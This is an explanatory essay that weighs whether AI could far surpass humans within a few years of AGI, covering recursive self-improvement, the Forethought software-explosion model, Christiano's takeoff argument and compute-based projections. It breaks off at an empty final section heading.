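# Could AI become far more capable than humans within a few years of AGI?

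## The claim, and what AGI and superhuman AI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, at a comparable cost. Computing pioneers argued as early as the 1950s that machines at that level would not stay there for long, because designing machines is itself intellectual work and the machines could do it too. The modern version of the argument has five parts:

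1. Companies build AGI.
2. AI takes over the research that improves AI.
3. AI progress speeds up, since far more research now gets done.
4. Within a few years AI far surpasses the best people in most fields of intellectual work.
5. Governments and other institutions have only those few years in which to react.

The second and third parts form a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI.

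One can accept some of the five and reject others. AI might take over the research and progress might still be very slow, for example because a shortage of chips delays every experiment. Progress might also be rapid in programming but minimal in medicine. The "few years" timescale is a separate claim. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the words "soon after" in the premises of his formal argument and stipulated that they meant "within decades". He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, but he did not rest the argument on it.

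### Three thresholds

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task that AI developers do. Superhuman AI is AI far better than the best people across most fields of intellectual work. Chalmers's top grade of AI, "AI++", expresses a similar idea. It exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He distinguished it from "AI+", which only has to exceed the most intelligent human. A program that is better than every mathematician at mathematics but no better than anyone at running a hospital is neither AI+ nor AI++.

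The definition of AGI should include cost because companies could add few AI researchers if each one cost ten times a human salary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include the same condition in their threshold for research, which requires that AI be able to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers for the same money. They add that companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

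AI may well take over AI research before AGI arrives, though most people picture the opposite order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why AI research could be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success. The companies that would automate it have a strong commercial motive and know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

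The time between AGI and superhuman AI depends partly on whether AI takes over AI research before or after AGI arrives. Suppose AI takes over the research first, AGI arrives four years later, and superhuman AI arrives a year after that. By the time AGI arrives, progress has been speeding up for four years and AI has probably already passed the best people in many fields, so the remaining gap is short. If AGI comes first, the gap may be longer, because an AI that can do "nearly all" intellectual work may still be unable to do a few research tasks, and these could slow progress until AI masters them too. Forecasters who agree on every date in the first case can still seem to disagree if one says superhuman AI will come "a year after AGI" and the other says "five years after AI takes over the research".

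### Has AGI arrived?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had made the claim before using a modest definition of AGI, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

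Astra's results explain why both camps can feel confident. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compares Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics test with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office processes, and its 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time.

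Which of these numbers matter depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns something new. Google DeepMind grades systems by performance and breadth. By the definition given at the start, AGI has not arrived, because a system that fails more than half the tasks on an office benchmark does not do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. By a definition based on novel puzzles, one could argue that it has, although the team behind the ARC tests said it does not claim Astra is AGI.

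The claim that AI could become far more capable than humans within a few years of AGI depends less on which systems are called AGI than on whether AI can do AI research. Chan and colleagues note that AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. How much this speeds up their research is harder to measure.

### The inputs to AI progress

AI developers use chips, algorithms, data and the work of researchers to make better AI. Chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. Compute used to test ideas is called experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Data was once mostly text from the internet, but increasingly it also includes problems with checkable answers, which a model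 attempts many times, learning from the attempts that succeed.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, which range from a factor of 1.5 a year for the first and longest phase of training at small scale to a factor of 10 a year for the whole process.

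Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who triples both in a year can train a model that would have taken nine times the previous year's compute with the previous year's methods. The measure is useful because it puts hardware and software improvements on one scale. Better algorithms could raise effective compute even if the stock of chips stopped growing, and the most dramatic versions of the claim depend on this.

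It is hard to tell from past progress how far better algorithms alone would take AI, because chips and staff have grown at the same time. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and total staff at the leading companies two- to threefold. Some of the ideas behind past progress may have worked only because those chips were available.

Effective compute also doesn't measure how capable the resulting AI is. For that, many analysts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general AI capability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use it as their measure, though they acknowledge it has flaws. Any such score depends on a choice of scale. Chalmers noted early on that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on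 which it fails. The claim that AI progress is exponential therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the quantity. For example, if a score rises ten points with every doubling of effective compute, and effective compute doubles every six months, then effective compute grows exponentially while the score rises in a straight line.

### Exponential and accelerating growth

In the strong form of the claim, growth is faster than exponential, because the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant. People often call the whole claim exponential, including this form.

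Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software alone doubles algorithmic efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI fully automated AI research and no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute, slowed progress, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, on their central estimates.

| Doublings completed | Efficiency, compared with the start | Months needed if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Months needed if each doubling takes 76% as long as the last |
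|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 128 times | 31.5 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 512 times | 40.5 | 17.2 |

At the third doubling, the accelerating path is only three months ahead, which an outside observer with noisy data could easily miss. By the ninth, it is almost two years ahead. Even the constant path reaches the ninth doubling, a 512-fold gain, in under three and a half years, so a person can expect AI to change enormously within a few years of AGI without believing that progress will accelerate.

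If the last column continued forever, the total would never pass 19 months, so the model implies infinite efficiency by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers expect such a model to stop fitting reality before that date, and they disagree about how far AI will advance before it does.

Researchers use "intelligence explosion" in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the infinite case. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which is the sense relevant to the real world. An explosion driven by software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

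### Good's argument and the step he left out

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published a first version of the full argument in 1959. The famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

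Good also guessed at the gap between AGI and superhuman AI. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no argument for the figure.

For decades afterward, most discussion of the idea took place outside universities. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" for it in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) insisted that superhuman minds were its essence, and that without them the world would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularized the term recursive self-improvement, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to many more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Early predictions of when this would happen were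 wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected the singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

Good's "unquestionably" is also too strong. His premises imply that a machine could design a better machine, but not how much better it would be or how long the design would take. Chalmers gives an example in which the first gain in intelligence is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. If the gain instead stayed at 10% and each generation took a year, intelligence would double roughly every seven years. That exponential growth would eventually leave people behind, but the doubling time would never get shorter.

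Acceleration requires a further assumption, and in 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed one about computer speed. If machines do the research that doubles the speed of computers, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other.

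Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much timing matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction rate doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky rightly declines to argue by analogy from uranium to minds, but in any feedback loop the same gain per round produces much faster growth when the rounds are shorter.

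Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks it has been neglected in recent models. The doubling time can shrink even if rounds don't get shorter. If every round takes a year and the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three. This kind of acceleration requires each round to bring a larger gain than the last, and Ord proves that it can never reach infinity in a finite time while the rounds stay the same length. In AI, the length of a round depends heavily on what is improving. Better software can be used in the research almost at once, a new model may need a training run of three months or more, and a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used.

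## The view that better software would make AI superhuman within about a year

Because companies can use better software so quickly, some researchers think AI could become superhuman within about a year of taking over AI research, using only the chips companies already have. The most detailed case comes from Forethought, a nonprofit research group. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how fast and how far this acceleration would go.

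Chan and colleagues make a similar case. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the agreement between the three papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

None of these authors predicts an explosion with confidence. Eth and Davidson call one "at least decently likely" if the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes to slow progress. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion is possible, that existing evidence is consistent with it, and that governments should prepare.

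### A workforce that companies can copy

Training a human researcher takes years and produces one researcher, while a company that has trained an AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the leading models of early 2025, with each copy writing about ten words a second, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

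Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running models to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the authors count that many tokens as one researcher's working day:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

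That is 20 million researchers. The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which gives a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A different method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. That is still ten times the number of people who work at all the leading AI companies, by Epoch AI's rough count.

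The 20 million figure depends on the assumption that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It might need far more, because models often do better when they think for longer, and the first AI to match experts at everything may do so by using enormous amounts of compute on each task. If a day's work took 1,000 times as much compute as the estimate allows, the figure would fall from 20 million researchers to 20,000. Eth and Davidson themselves give an example in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so 10 million AI systems do only as much as a few thousand people.

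They expect such costs to fall soon afterward, with good evidence. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and a substantial part of the drop came from better software. At those rates, a 100-fold drop takes between eight months and a little over two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. But a delay of eight months or two years at the start is a serious problem for a claim about a single year.

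The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would do research with every chip it uses to run models. Those chips now serve ChatGPT's users, so the company would have to give up revenue to reassign them. But even a tenth of them would be enough to run 2 million AI researchers.

Davidson told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". Transformer compares adding AI copies to going from a single family working on AI to a city the size of New York, but the comparison works only if the copies are as good as the people in the family. Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If quality matters that much, a modest improvement in the AI would be worth more than a large increase in the number of copies, which could also help their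 case.

They also suggest imagining the opposite change, in which the leading companies have a tenth of their researchers or everyone there works at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is fair evidence that research labor matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding labor, because a million extra researchers would start on a company's worst projects, whereas losing most of its staff would make it drop its best ones.

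Copies can also be fast. An AI that thinks at 30 times human speed gets through an eight-hour day in 16 minutes and a year in about 12 days. When a better version is ready, the company can replace every copy almost immediately, which it can't do with people or chips. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, so feedback in technology isn't new, but Chan and colleagues think AI would differ in how much of the work it does. A better AI speeds up only a small part of the research while people still do most of it, but speeds up all of it once AI does all the work.

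### How progress could keep accelerating on the same chips

Adding millions of researchers would speed up progress once. For progress to keep getting faster, the workforce has to grow faster than the research gets harder. Eth and Davidson explain this with a toy model in which a fixed stock of chips runs a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

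Each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last, because the easy ideas are gone. If each takes three times as many papers (2, then 6, then 18) while the workforce only doubles each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this went on forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, where the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty and every doubling takes two months.

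Outside the toy model, researchers describe this balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1, but if r is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates until r falls or another constraint limits it.

Progress that slows over time can still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they suppose that it doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times more efficient in under a year. They roughly compare this to a year of today's progress from software and chips together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

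The accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated starts at today's pace, with no initial jump, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. On their numbers, most of the acceleration comes after the first year. For AI to become superhuman within a year, the path would also need a large jump at the start, or a higher r.

### The Forethought model

Davidson and Houlden include both the jump and the acceleration. They imagine a company in which AI does all the AI research and nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check that they are safe or get legal advice. The company's research compute never grows. Progress in this scenario is faster than a cautious company would allow, because there are no pauses, but probably slower than it would be in reality, because a real company would keep buying chips.

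"Full automation" could mean anything from replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI to replacing each with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden consistently define it as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person and 30 times as fast. Research labor therefore grows 900-fold. A company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000, which is fewer than the lowest figure in Chan and colleagues' range.

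The model has three main parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software progress becomes when AI takes over | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because experiments need compute as well as labor, and the company has no more compute than before. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's work. In a simple economic model with Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 2.8, for a total speed-up of about 15-fold.

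Other methods gave similar numbers. Five AI researchers estimated that all AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, which implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the software figure rose to 28. Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute led to an estimate of 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than any of these software estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation.

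The simulation then runs one doubling at a time. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software has recently doubled every three months, on a measure that also counts gains in ability, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. After each doubling, the model updates the doubling time:

new doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

A fourth, less important parameter, p, measures how much extra parallel labor speeds up progress. With its median value of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the median case is close to steady progress at a much higher speed. The value of r also falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so any acceleration ends when r drops below 1, well before those limits.

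Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They also tried two variants. In one, the company has to keep training new models from scratch and uses some of the efficiency gains to shorten the training. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once.

| Version of the model | 3 or more years of progress in one year | 10 or more years in one year | 3 or more years in four months | 10 or more years in four months |
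|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The authors ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so the main results are about 60%, 20%, 40% and 10%. Ten years of progress in one year is more likely with gradual automation, probably because that version starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, and so uses a higher r and more distant limits.

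A "year of progress" here means a year of recent progress from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. Making these in one year requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. Making ten years of progress in one year requires an average of twenty times that pace.

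The one-year results come mainly from the range that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speed-up. The chance of drawing a number above 6 from that range is 60%, and the chance of drawing one above 20 is 17%, which are almost exactly the model's results. Progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others, and over one year the two effects roughly cancel out. Many of the runs behind the four-month results depend on acceleration, because those results require software to improve at 18 and 60 times its recent pace. An initial speed-up above 18 has a probability of only about 21%, and one of 60 is outside the range.

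Davidson and Houlden use past progress to estimate how capable AI would be at the end of such a year. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent for a paragraph, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They conclude that an equal advance from systems that already match top experts in AI research would produce AI that is "significantly superhuman in many broad domains".

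They also give an example based on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 30 times as fast, into 30 million that are each 120 times as fast as the expert. Each would surpass a top expert in ability by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one. Making six years of progress in one year is less likely than making three, so this example shows a fairly extreme outcome rather than a typical one.

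The step from fast progress to superhuman AI is the least developed part of the argument. The model uses a single number for how good AI is at AI research, and doesn't separately measure ability in medicine, law or management. AI that is much better than people at AI research might soon become better at those too, but the simulation can't show that it would. The year also starts when AI takes over AI research, which may happen before or after AGI.

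### Are the results too precise?

Readers of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that it uses far more statistical machinery than its evidence can support. One questioned the estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times more efficient, asking why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million. The paper combines this guess with several others to estimate how far software is from its limits. The worry was that people who saw a simulation and a table of percentages would assume solid evidence supported them.

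Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Without the simulation, he would have had the same guesses but a worse idea of what they implied, and other people couldn't have substituted their own. He agreed that the limits of software are much more uncertain than his range suggests. When he raised the upper end of that range by a factor of a million, the odds of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the odds of making ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

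Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They also warn that it describes only how much improvement past research effort has produced, not how AI would improve software. Because it assumes smooth trends, it probably gives too little weight to the possibility of a radically new kind of AI, or of methods that stop working soon after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden do stand by a vaguer claim, that over a year AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and could potentially be more than 10 times as fast. They think it won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

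The objection is strongest against the odds of ten years of progress in one, which change noticeably with a parameter that nobody knows how to estimate. The odds of three years in one are less sensitive to that parameter and depend mostly on the initial speed-up. The evidence for that speed-up is a few researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has experienced, and a formula that makes a debatable assumption. It sets the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute, or how easily one can replace the other, at 1. At that value, more labor always speeds up research, however scarce compute is, but at any lower value a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research no matter how many AI researchers are added.

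Readers who disagree with the initial speed-up can redo the main calculation by hand. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays at that speed, the first year brings four years of progress, compared with a year and a half if it becomes only three times as fast.

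## The view that steady progress would do it in several years

AI could also become superhuman without its progress speeding up. Suppose millions of AIs doing research only make up for the growing difficulty of the research, so that AI improves after AGI at about the pace it does now. At that pace, AI went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing research mathematics in seven years. People who hold this second view think a few more years of such progress would be enough. The view doesn't depend on an initial jump or a high value of r, but most versions of it depend on companies continuing to buy far more chips every year.

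### Christiano's case against a sudden jump

The view goes back to *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought it unlikely that somebody would build AGI in a fairly ordinary world and quickly leave everyone else behind, as many people who worried about AI at the time pictured. A worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, he argued, so somebody builds it first. An AI slightly worse than AGI would be almost as useful, and it would already have transformed the economy by the time AGI arrived. Companies would also have AI that was mediocre at improving AI before they had AI that was great at it.

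Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years, rather than months or decades. This view became known as "slow takeoff", which is confusing because it involves growth several times faster than today's. He expected growth to accelerate, but he didn't expect the acceleration to start abruptly at AGI.

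Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees build almost nothing. If AI is similar, the last system before AGI might be nearly useless. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas companies try to make every model as useful as they can. Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021, arguing that a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001, so a small improvement could turn a mediocre self-improver into an explosive one. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to stop early AI from doubling the economy, however good it was.

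So far, Yudkowsky looks right about adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But AI has become a huge business before AGI, as Christiano expected, and his prediction about the economy could still come true.

### Three more years at the recent pace

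Christiano's argument doesn't say how much better AI would get each year. One can estimate this from the growth of effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year:

12³ ≈ 1,700 and 15³ ≈ 3,400 times in three years

Models have gained about 6.5 points on the ECI each time effective compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Three years would therefore add:

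6.5 × ln(1,700) ≈ 48 points, or 6.5 × ln(3,400) ≈ 53 points

That is about three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a rough idea of what that gap means in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model than Opus 4.8, succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks.

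Newer estimates of the growth rates are higher. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses that algorithmic efficiency, including the effect of better data, rises tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year, adding 76 points in three years.

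But AI hasn't been improving that fast. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At 6.5 points per factor of e, that implies about ninefold growth in effective compute a year, not 50-fold. Ho's guess may be too high, or training compute may have grown much less than fivefold. Ho notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency with no growth in training compute would add 15 points a year, close to the measured rate. If so, steady progress depends less on bigger training runs than the usual calculation suggests.

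| What continues for three years | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| The index rises as slowly as it has for non-reasoning models (6 points a year) | 2.5-fold (implied) | 18 |
| Efficiency triples each year, training compute stops growing | 3-fold | 21 |
| The index rises as it has since September 2024 | 9-fold (implied) | 42 |
| Efficiency triples, training compute grows 4- to 5-fold | 12- to 15-fold | 48–53 |
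| Efficiency grows 10-fold, training compute 5-fold | 50-fold | 76 |

The 42-point figure is the most trustworthy because it doesn't require separating the effects of software and chips. Estimates of the software part alone vary enormously. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Even projecting from the 42-point figure requires assuming that the years after AGI will resemble the period since September 2024. Reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement, and sustaining that rate might take another equally important invention.

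The score also can't show whether AI would be superhuman at the end. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and interprets it by converting it into expected scores on existing benchmarks. A model 42 points beyond AGI would probably get nearly everything right on those benchmarks, so its score would be little help in comparing it with the best surgeon or judge.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought compare models directly instead. GPT-4, the 2023 model that could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history, used roughly a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect at least one more increase of that size before training runs reach their limits, and at the rates they use, it would take just over four years. They think it fairly likely that such an increase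 over the models of early 2025 would produce AI that surpasses the smartest human researchers in almost every important field. This comparison is easier to picture than an index score, but nobody knows whether a second millionfold increase would add as much ability as the first.

### More copies each year

Even if AI systems stopped getting smarter once they matched human researchers, companies could run more of them every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many equally good AI researchers as the year before, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would multiply every year instead of growing by a few percent.

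Their argument doesn't require AI to speed up its own improvement. In their moderate scenario, training compute and efficiency both grow more slowly than they have recently. In the conservative one, training runs have already reached their maximum size by the time AI matches human researchers. The paper starts with a hypothetical 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, in a world with about 10 million human ones. The last row of the table shows how long the AI researchers would take to match the human ones in number.

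| | Recent pace | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | None |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in compute for running AI | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Yearly growth in AI research effort | At least 25-fold | At least 12-fold | About 5-fold |
| Years from 100,000 to 10 million AI researchers | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

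The tenfold fall in running costs is probably too high for this purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it largely on prices, which fell from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold among openly available models once the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own paper suggests something similar. By its calculation, halving running costs by training smaller models takes four times as much effective training compute, so a tenfold increase in that compute would cut running costs only about threefold.

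If software gains tripled the number of copies each chip could run every year, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies after three years. If the number of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, the AI workforce would grow 7.5-fold a year and reach 10 million in 2.3 years. Hardware may be growing faster than that, as Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. The argument therefore still works with the lower figure for software.

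Its numbers can't be added to the ECI calculation, because a company can use a better algorithm to make a smarter model or to run more copies of a model as good as the last one, but it can't get the full benefit of both. More copies alone also don't make AI superhuman. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that greater ability can be worth more than greater numbers, so they expect companies to use part of the gains to make smarter models. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time, beat a "world" team. Tens of thousands of people voted on the team's moves, with suggestions from four world-class players.

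### People still choosing the direction

These calculations don't cover what people would be doing in the meantime. Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, existing AI spreads through the economy but the trend stalls, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce good research judgment. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends largely on the supply of compute. Anthropic considers the first future unlikely and thinks the evidence points toward the second.

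In the second future, the work that people still do limits how fast progress can go, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people's share of the work is 5% and they can't do it any faster, progress can never be more than 20 times as fast as before, even if AI does everything else instantly. If their share is half, the limit is two times. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

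A limit of 20 still allows far more acceleration than the steady view requires. Anthropic expects gains to compound even if its models never develop good research judgment, because each person would direct much more work. Its second scenario supports the idea that progress can be fast with people in charge, but not any particular number of years, because Anthropic gives no date for superhuman AI in any of the three scenarios.

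### Whether the pace can last

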